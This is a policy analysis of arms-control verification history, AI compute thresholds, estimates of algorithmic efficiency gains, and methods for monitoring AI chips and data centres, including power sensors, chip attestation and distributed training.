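These theories treat the required level of detection as a fact about the weapon and the two states. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that governments decide it politically. They agree on verification when the important players, at home and abroad, want a treaty and think that workable monitoring will not cost too much. Agreement is difficult partly because rivals are tempted to cheat and spy, but people who oppose a treaty for other reasons can make it harder by demanding more certainty.

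The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which put more weight on inspections. It also announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be verified satisfactorily, which suggests that better seismometers would not have changed its policy.

Gallagher's theory predicts that a gap will remain when a powerful group wants to use it, whatever the sensors can do. It explains the failure to ban MIRV tests better than Coe and Vaynman's model does, and it fits the American insistence on keeping laboratory work. It also fits the reluctance to discuss Mirzayanov's book in 2009, although that had more to do with secrecy than with verification standards. But the theory is hard to disprove, because when a treaty fails, a historian can nearly always find someone influential who did not want it.

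A more pessimistic view, which draws on the strategist Colin Gray, is that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process. This view fits the MIRV case but does not easily explain START I, under which the Soviet Union agreed to give up half of its largest missiles.

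### What a count of 128 agreements adds

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used a much larger sample of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, taken from a database at Uppsala University. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight, from highest to lowest: independent verification, self-reporting by states, consultation only, and no oversight.

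Nearly 40 percent of the agreements had no oversight. New agreements with independent verification were concentrated in the 1990s, with 17 in that decade, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s.

This timing is evidence that politics left the gaps open, since sensors did not get worse after 1999. When Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002, American and Russian inspectors were already counting warheads under START I, but the new treaty had no verification rules of its own. Vaynman's later work may help explain the timing. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of her book, uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make rivals more willing to agree, and the end of the Soviet Union caused a great deal of such uncertainty.

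However, the count is fairly rough. The team produced it in a two-day research sprint and gave a minor regional agreement the same weight as START I. An agreement without oversight provisions may still be well monitored, as the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s were. The categories are also unclear. The article defines verified compliance as checking by an independent body but includes New START, under which the two parties inspected each other. Most importantly, the team did not measure technological change. Its conclusion that the missing oversight was a political choice is plausible, but the count alone cannot rule out technical obstacles.

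### The trouble with famous failures

MIRVs, laboratory testing and the Novichoks are well known because people believe that something went wrong. A list of such cases leaves out treaties that technology never overtook, which makes technology seem more damaging to treaties than it usually is. It also leaves out treaties that nobody signed because verification looked impossible, such as a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and this hides some of the damage technology does.

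Historians can also find foresight easily because they know which warnings to look for. Officials at the time prepared for some developments that never came, such as SS-9 missiles with eight warheads each, and for others that had still not come when the ABM Treaty ended, such as lasers in place of interceptor missiles. Someone predicted MIRVs, but a reasonable negotiator might not have been able to pick out that prediction from all the others. By 1972, though, the United States had already deployed MIRVs, so negotiators did not have to rely on predictions.

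Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of the selection problem by examining 24 weapons technologies, including some that no treaty covers. But they record whether states reached an agreement and how they monitored it, not whether it later stopped limiting the danger. A fairer test would take all 128 agreements in the Uppsala database and check whether, in each case, the weapons changed in a way that mattered and what the negotiators knew at the time. Without such a test, the famous cases show that governments sometimes leave gaps knowingly, but not how often they do so.

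## Compute thresholds for AI and the growth of capability per unit of computation

Rules for advanced AI are mostly based on compute, the computation used to train or run a model. The usual measure is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Developers keep getting more capability out of each operation, so models below a fixed threshold can become more capable, just as warhead numbers could grow under SALT I's launcher freeze once each missile carried more of them.

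### Why regulators count training compute

A developer can work out how much compute a training run will use before it starts:

*training compute = chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training*

A company with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days. A regulator who knows the company's plan for a training run can tell in advance whether it will cross a threshold, whereas tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists.

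Training takes far more hardware than running the finished model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Large training runs therefore happen in big data centres, which are hard to hide.

Compute has also tracked capability fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among models built with the same methods and data, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

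*capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + quality of algorithms and data*

Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 points. The 0.168 figure is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, and the value varies a good deal between families.

The scale measures general ability, not danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a training run as only "sometimes a proxy for risk". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that even if inspectors can prove a run stayed below a limit, someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger.

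### The thresholds in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes. Most American laws and bills use 10²⁶ FLOP, which is ten times higher. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* for the states, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* for an earlier federal bill.

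| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra safety duties | In force |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Enacted |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, plus outside audits of large developers | Awaiting signature in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ | The model counts as a "frontier model" | Bill, since revised |
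| Federal bill of 2025 | 10²⁶ | Developers hand over code, data and model weights on request | Bill |
| Barnett's international agreement | No figure given | Training prohibited | Proposal |

The enacted laws use the compute threshold to decide which developers have to report, plan and submit to checks. None of them limits how much compute a developer may use. Proposed international agreements are stricter. Barnett's would ban training above the threshold and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. Daley outlines a milder agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them.

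*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of rules that use compute thresholds for AI, found that every existing threshold counts training compute and that none creates a duty based on inference, which means running the model after training.

### How quickly a threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so the same capability takes less training compute each year. If the requirement halves every *d* months, a model that once needed *C* FLOP will need, after *t* months:

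*compute needed = C ÷ 2^(t/d)*

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. A developer could then match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far below the American thresholds. Less than three months later, the required run would also fall below the European threshold.

For some time, the standard estimate was that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the 2024 study behind this estimate, which compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The study covered only pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

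Most newer estimates show faster progress. Ho and colleagues used their capability formula to estimate how quickly its second term, the quality of algorithms and data, was rising among the best models, and got 0.297 points a year. Dividing by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e* to the power of 1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold a year. Repeating the calculation for each Llama family separately gave factors of 4, 5 and 20, with uncertainty ranging from 1 to 50.

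The best models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year. Their figures also suggest that these models would still gain about 0.3 points a year if an agreement froze the size of training runs.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each of several capability levels, Scher measured how fast the least compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgment was about 60-fold a year.

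This method's results depend heavily on which models are included. At one capability level, six models released within seven months implied an improvement of 30,000-fold a year, while another level implied only twofold. A critic suspected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 had made the starting level of compute unusually high. Scher removed Grok 3 and one other model, which lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. Newer models may also have been trained more on benchmark-like tasks, which would make progress look faster than it is. Scher forecast a 20-fold improvement for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

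A third method uses the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) subtracts the contribution of growing compute from the growth in task length and attributes the rest to better methods, which gives about 3.5-fold a year. That estimate includes training after pretraining, but its measure of how much compute helps is based on only two model families.

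Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the evidence in February 2026. Its writer, Anson Ho, who also led the benchmark study, guessed that capability per unit of computation grows tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The table applies the central estimates to a model that originally took 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Needed after two years |
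|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of pretraining | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI's guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 3 months | 4 × 10²³ |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 3 × 10²² |

The largest estimate in the last column is about 500 times the smallest. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor, since companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and partly because the studies measure different things. Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier, where developers are trying to do something new, from catch-up, where others reproduce a known capability with less compute. Catch-up is the relevant measure for a government worried about a particular dangerous capability spreading,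 and it is probably faster.

In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, a model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than two-fifths of the European threshold. It was one of two models in Scher's data to score above 65 on the capability index he used.

Evidence also suggests that the gains depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency improvement that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model to measure what each had contributed. Together, the changes they tested made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as one of the older design. Most of the historical gain seemed to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. The more important was the switch to the Transformer, the design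 behind today's language models.

If that is right, someone with a small hidden cluster benefits much less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates imply. But the researchers extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training, which may account for much of the recent progress.

AI may itself speed up the erosion of compute thresholds. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make algorithms much more efficient without another large training run.

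### Capability that the count misses

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, with little or no addition to the training total.

The simplest way to get more capability from a trained model is to let it reason for longer before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41 on the index Scher used when it answered directly and 50 when it reasoned first, according to a comment on Scher's post. Toby Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. He adds that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute.

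Extra inference also costs money every time someone uses the model. Barnett points out that if dangerous performance takes a lot of inference, it may be possible only on large clusters that are already monitored. A rule on training compute is therefore weakest when a modest amount of extra inference is enough to make a model dangerous.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, taught models to use long reasoning well. Epoch AI's review cites a 2025 estimate that early reasoning models achieved a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into training a smaller model after pretraining.

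On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. By their formula, gaining those 0.56 points from compute alone would have required a training run about 28 times larger. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gain, because GPT-5 also reasoned for longer during the tests and OpenAI had probably improved its other methods. But a regulator who judged the two models by training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 as the more capable.

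A law can count this later training toward its threshold, as California's does. That helps when reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, but some later training uses very little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining. Adding 1 percent to a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP still leaves it below 10²⁶.

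Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97 percent of a larger language model's performance for about 3 percent of its training compute. Much less public data exists on how far distillation reduces the training compute needed for today's best models. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation and still found that efficiency improved sixfold a year, so distillation cannot explain all of the recent gains.

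The usual compute count for a distilled model covers its own training but not the compute that went into its teacher. A rule could require developers to add the two together, but inspectors would then have to establish where the training data came from. Distillation also requires a stronger model to exist first, so it matters less under a worldwide ban that stops anyone from training one than under a reporting rule, which lets the first developer train the model and others copy the result with much less compute.

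### What thresholds can still do

Defenders of compute thresholds point out that new capabilities usually appear first in very large training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the compute used for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. New frontier models therefore tend to exceed a fixed threshold by a growing margin, even as older capabilities come to require less compute than the threshold.

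Governments have some time to prepare before a new capability can be reproduced below a compute threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the American threshold. If the compute needed to reproduce it falls threefold a year, it will drop below the threshold in about 18 months. At sixfold a year the delay is about 11 months, and at 16-fold it is about 7. A government could use that time to test the first model and prepare defences, provided it learned of the run promptly.

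Daley similarly defends training compute as a warning sign that can appear before a model is finished, but does not expect it to remain a good proxy for capability permanently. GPT-5 shows that the largest training run does not always produce the best model. The argument for using compute is therefore stronger for a rule meant to give notice of new capabilities than for one meant to keep them from spreading.

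A threshold can also serve as a filter. LawAI, a legal research institute, told a California working group that compute was an excellent first test of which models a law should cover, and recommended combining it with capability evaluations. *Beyond Training* likewise supports using thresholds to find potentially powerful models, but not to govern what happens after training.

Most of the laws already work this way, so if a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer only has to do some paperwork and testing. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because nobody may be required to test it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism applies most to rules that consider only compute.

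### Changing the number

Lawmakers have mostly accepted that their thresholds will need revision, but the procedures differ. California's law provides for regular recommendations on its definitions, and New York's gives officials some power to make rules. Under the federal bill of 2025, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

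The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft released in 2026, would require annual recommendations on the compute threshold, beginning by January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall about 17-fold between June 2026 and that date. To cover the same capability, an official would then have to recommend a threshold of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶.

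Ord suggests a two-level threshold that would cover models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and models above a lower figure, perhaps 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to benefit from large amounts of inference. This would cover many reasoning models that the present American thresholds miss. However, regulators would have to decide which kinds of later training count, and since reasoning is now standard, the lower figure might soon apply to nearly every serious model.

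Another approach is to regulate the pace of development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress in December 2026. The Act would let a government agency require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing frontier models. A limit on capability growth would track the danger more closely than a count of operations, but regulators would have to rely on tests whose results depend on how much reasoning the model is allowed. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

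Lowering a threshold brings more organizations under the rule. In the earlier example, a company needed 10,000 chips for 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, after two years the company could get the same capability in the same time with about 1,100 chips, or about 280 if efficiency improves sixfold a year. Many more companies, universities and government laboratories can obtain 280 chips than 10,000.

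A national law can soften this by exempting small firms. The Great American AI Act would cover only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A treaty could hardly use that test, because a secret government project may have no revenue.

International monitoring would also become harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues examine methods meant for projects that run thousands of chips for several months, partly so that inspectors can leave smaller projects alone. Barnett expects that lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters would make monitoring more difficult and intrusive. He thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model.

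Barnett therefore argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research, especially work that makes general-purpose models more capable. He suggests that inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. This may be practical while relatively few people can advance the frontier, but it would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors would also have to monitor scientists' ideas, which are much harder to count than large machines.

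## Monitoring chips and data centres, and the changes in AI development that would weaken it

A limit on compute is of little use unless inspectors can find the machines and work out what they have been used for. Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper from July 2025, and Scher and Thiergart, in a survey first issued in November 2024, describe the main ways to do this. Both teams assume that a capable government might try hard to deceive the inspectors, and both found that most of the technical methods were not ready. Researchers tested several of these methods in 2026.

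### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that inspectors have to check:

- The work that a developer declares really took place as described.
- That work obeys the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large jobs.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre or collection of chips.

A government that wants to cheat will falsify whichever claim the inspectors check least well, so the scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part.

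| Method | Input | Check | Result | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Owners' lists of chips and their locations | Inspectors count a sample on site | Missing or undeclared chips | Under 1 year |
| Satellites | Pictures of buildings and power equipment | Analysts compare them with declared sites | Suspect sites | Under 1 year |
| Attestation | Signed statements from chips | Software checks the signatures and compares the statements with declarations | A chip's location or a record of its work | 2 to 5 years |
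| Network limits and taps | Traffic between chips | Equipment caps the traffic or compares it with declared work | Unexplained traffic | Under 1 year for limits; taps need new hardware |
| Power sensors | Electricity use | Software compares it with recordings of permitted work | Suspected hidden work | Under 2 years |
| Partial re-running | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Trusted computers repeat random segments | Whether declared work took place | 1 to 5 years |
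| Interviews and whistleblowers | Accounts from staff | Inspectors look for contradictions and reports of violations | Leads on any kind of violation | Little preparation |

The times in years are Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates, which assume strong political support. The entries for network taps and staff follow Baker and colleagues.

### Counting chips and watching buildings

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count a sample of the chips and install cameras. None of this needs new technology, but governments would have to let the inspectors in.

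The chips already sold are harder to trace. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. No central register of AI chips existed when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

Random checks work well against large diversions. Suppose a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. If inspectors look for 300 randomly chosen chips, they have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding that at least one is missing. The method assumes that dangerous AI needs many specialised chips, and that those chips come from a few factories.

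Satellites can help find undeclared sites. Outside analysts already use satellite images. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database last updated on 23 November 2026, combines them with permit records to estimate the computing capacity and power use of large sites. According to the database, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which gives analysts several chances to photograph the construction.

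However, a satellite picture is unlikely to show whether a data centre contains AI chips or ordinary servers. Scher and Thiergart think a search for buildings might be effective if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. Baker and colleagues treat satellites as a supplement, because a state could disguise or hide a site.

### Attestation by chips

A chip that holds a secret cryptographic key can sign a statement, and others can check that the signature is genuine. In the simplest use, the chip replies to servers in known places, and the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from them. In a more ambitious system, the chip would sign a record of the code, data and model it used. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of this already exists as open-source software. Britain's AI Security Institute has used related chip features in a pilot programme of confidential safety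 tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

No other method gives such a direct view of what a chip is doing. But inspectors have to trust that the owner has not extracted the key and that the manufacturer has not left a secret way in. Similar security features have a poor record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

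A cheaper option is to put a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought this would take one or two years to develop, plus a year to manufacture and install. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement by hardware among the mechanisms that did not meet the standard governments would need. A lack of funding may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on such processors, which is tiny compared with the cost of the chips.

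### Limits and taps on the network

When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data. A model that answers questions in text needs only a few dozen to a few hundred closely connected chips and sends out little data beyond its answers. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still run models for customers but could not easily combine for a large training run.

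Inspectors could check the wiring and leave cameras without seeing the developer's code. But such limits might also block permitted work with pictures or video, which involves much more data.

A network tap records traffic instead of limiting it, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. For a tap to record all the traffic between chips, engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware around them. Encrypted traffic is useless to inspectors unless the owner shares the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks, but the device is a schematic design, not a working system.

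### The 2026 tests of power sensors

Most of the new experimental evidence concerns electricity use. Chips already have built-in counters that measure it, but the owner's software reads those counters and could report false numbers. A separate sensor clamped around the power cable avoids that problem.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached such a sensor to a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models or did other work. Training has a recognisable pattern because the chip's power use dips briefly when it updates the model after each round of calculation. Software trained on recordings of some of the models could distinguish training, inference and other work on the rest with 97 percent accuracy.

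They then disguised the training in four ways. After the software had learned from three of the disguises, they tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the hardest, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent.

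A monitor can instead learn what permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else, so inspectors don't have to anticipate every disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

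That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in a large data centre. If it held for 100,000 chips with a sensor on each, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. But the rate is based on one alarm, which is too few to estimate it well. Software could look for patterns across many chips, but a test on one chip cannot show how well that would work. The model in the experiment was also tiny, with 168 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

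Kimpson's method also depends on the original recordings of permitted work. Leaving out one permitted activity entirely made the monitor raise alarms almost all the time during that activity, so inspectors would notice the mistake. Some other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors can catch some of these faults by running a known training job to see whether the monitor reacts.

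Regulators may find it easier to put one meter on a whole building than a sensor on every chip. Large training runs usually alternate, about once a second, between heavy calculation and a quieter period in which the chips exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm that drifts over time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tracks this rhythm with a technique that sonar operators use to follow a wandering tone.

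With a power meter that took at least two readings a second, the technique detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the technique caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. However, Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings instead of taking them from a real data centre, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

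Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computation took place. The energy an operation uses varies with the type of calculation and the data, so the same total can reflect very different amounts of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. The paper expresses this as a share of the work the chip could do in the same period on the declared type of calculation.

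| Case | Hidden work as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Theoretical worst case | 116 percent |
| Hidden work shown to be possible | at least 41 percent |
| Inspectors can also repeat the declared work, under the tightest restrictions | 5.9 percent |

The first figure exceeds 100 percent because chips can do some types of calculation faster than the declared type.

If the A100 results applied to a data centre that could do 10²⁷ operations during the monitoring period, 41 percent would be 4.1 × 10²⁶, about four times the American threshold. The best case, 5.9 percent, would be 5.9 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold but well above the European one. Power sensors are therefore much more useful combined with re-running than alone.

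### Repeating part of the declared work

In partial re-running, a developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training. Inspectors load one of these copies on computers that both sides trust, repeat the next stretch of training, and check whether the result approximately matches the next saved copy. They need to repeat only a random sample of these stretches. Yonadav Shavit described this approach in 2023, and researchers have since found that a developer might fake records that pass a simple version of the test. Baker and colleagues list better checks against faked records as an open problem.

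Re-running confirms what a developer says it did, but not that it did nothing else. For that, inspectors need a form of bookkeeping much like the IAEA's accounts for nuclear material:

*unexplained compute = capacity of the chips − declared work that inspectors have confirmed*

It is difficult to calculate precisely how much computation a training run should use. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might use 1.5 × 10²⁵, and inspectors would have to decide whether the extra 5 × 10²⁴ came from repeated calculations or from undeclared work.

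The method assumes that developers can closely reproduce their work and keep detailed records of it. It also requires them to load their code and models, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, onto the trusted computers. The two sides would first have to build computers that both trust not to leak those secrets.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues think that reports from staff could be the first verification method available. Inspectors would meet employees regularly, ask about a narrow list of agreed topics, and offer protection or rewards to anyone who reports a violation. National intelligence agencies could look for the same information without the other side's cooperation. Staff might also reveal tampering with the technical monitoring, so this method strengthens the others.

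Whistleblowing relies on AI projects needing many people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's report on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent, compared with 26 percent for 30 people. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a government would pick loyal staff and watch them.

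AI is also taking over some of these employees' work. Baker and colleagues expect that some managers, construction workers and maintenance staff would remain even if AI did all the engineering. They also mention requiring the AI systems that do the engineering to report violations, though someone could train that behaviour out of them.

### Training across distant sites

A training run is easiest to monitor when it takes place in one very large building, but developers have been moving away from that. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), companies had trained several frontier models across multiple data centres by mid-2025.

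In the usual method of training a model across several sites, each site works on part of the data and calculates how the model should change. The sites then exchange results and update their copies of the model together, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains. They do this after every batch of data, so they need very fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites, and Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a third.

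Google tested an advanced version of distributed training in 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how the company trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, roughly what existing internet links between data centres can provide. In simulations with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. It can also combine older and newer chips in the same training run.

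Other groups go further and train over the ordinary internet, with computers that belong to different people. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that about 20 participants trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), each with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A common rule of thumb gives the compute:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

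That comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the American one.

The developer Macrocosmos later trained a larger model, Orion-100B, with 100 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the training used 48 A100 chips in five American data centres and ran about 65 percent as fast as training in one place. The outlet's claim that this is the largest decentralised run ever announced is true of the number of parameters but probably not of the compute. At their theoretical maximum speed, 48 A100s would need about a year to match Covenant-72B's total.

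These projects are still far from the frontier. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the biggest models. Covenant-72B falls within that range. The compute used in such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips.

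A government that wanted to hide a training run would not face that obstacle, because it could use its own data centres and pay for better connections. Google's experiment is therefore the more relevant warning for a treaty. Network limits are weakened most, because they depend on large training runs needing much more data traffic than inference. A meter on one building may also miss the run, because each site does only part of the work and the regular rhythm depends on all the chips working in step. A chip inventory is affected much less, because it counts the chips wherever they are. Scher and Thiergart gave this as one reason to track chips.

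### Training that consists mostly of inference

Several of the methods also assume that inspectors can clearly distinguish training from inference. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear, because the model makes practice attempts at problems during training, and producing those attempts is inference. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-2, a training run by the company Prime Intellect, producing the attempts used four times as much compute as updating the model.

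A perfectly accurate sensor would therefore have classified 80 percent of the compute in that run as inference, even though all of it went into training a model. The chips that produce the attempts also don't have to be synchronised with the ones that update the model, so network limits and building-level power meters are less likely to detect them.

Running training and inference on the same chip is a smaller problem, since the 188 hidden periods that Kimpson's monitor detected were of this kind. It is harder to know what a developer does with the outputs of genuine inference, because electricity use may be the same whether they go to customers or into the next round of training. Attestation and re-running could in principle trace where the outputs went, if the records are complete.

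### Smaller clusters and hardware outside the scheme

As algorithms improve, developers can get the same result with smaller clusters. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the 10,000-chip run in the earlier example would need about 280 chips after two years. About five months later, it would fit inside one of the 128-chip groups that network limits would allow.

Inventories would also take much more work. If a country had diverted 280 chips out of a million, inspectors would have to look for about 10,700 randomly chosen chips, instead of 300, to have a 95 percent chance of finding one missing. A small project's power use can also be smaller than the error in power measurements, and small projects need fewer people who might reveal them. Scher and Thiergart already thought it would be hard to exempt data centres with only hundreds or low thousands of chips. Rahman (2026) recommends registering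 clusters by computing speed, memory or both.

Baker and colleagues, too, see monitoring mainly as a way to give governments time to prepare defences. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict chip manufacturing, at considerable cost.

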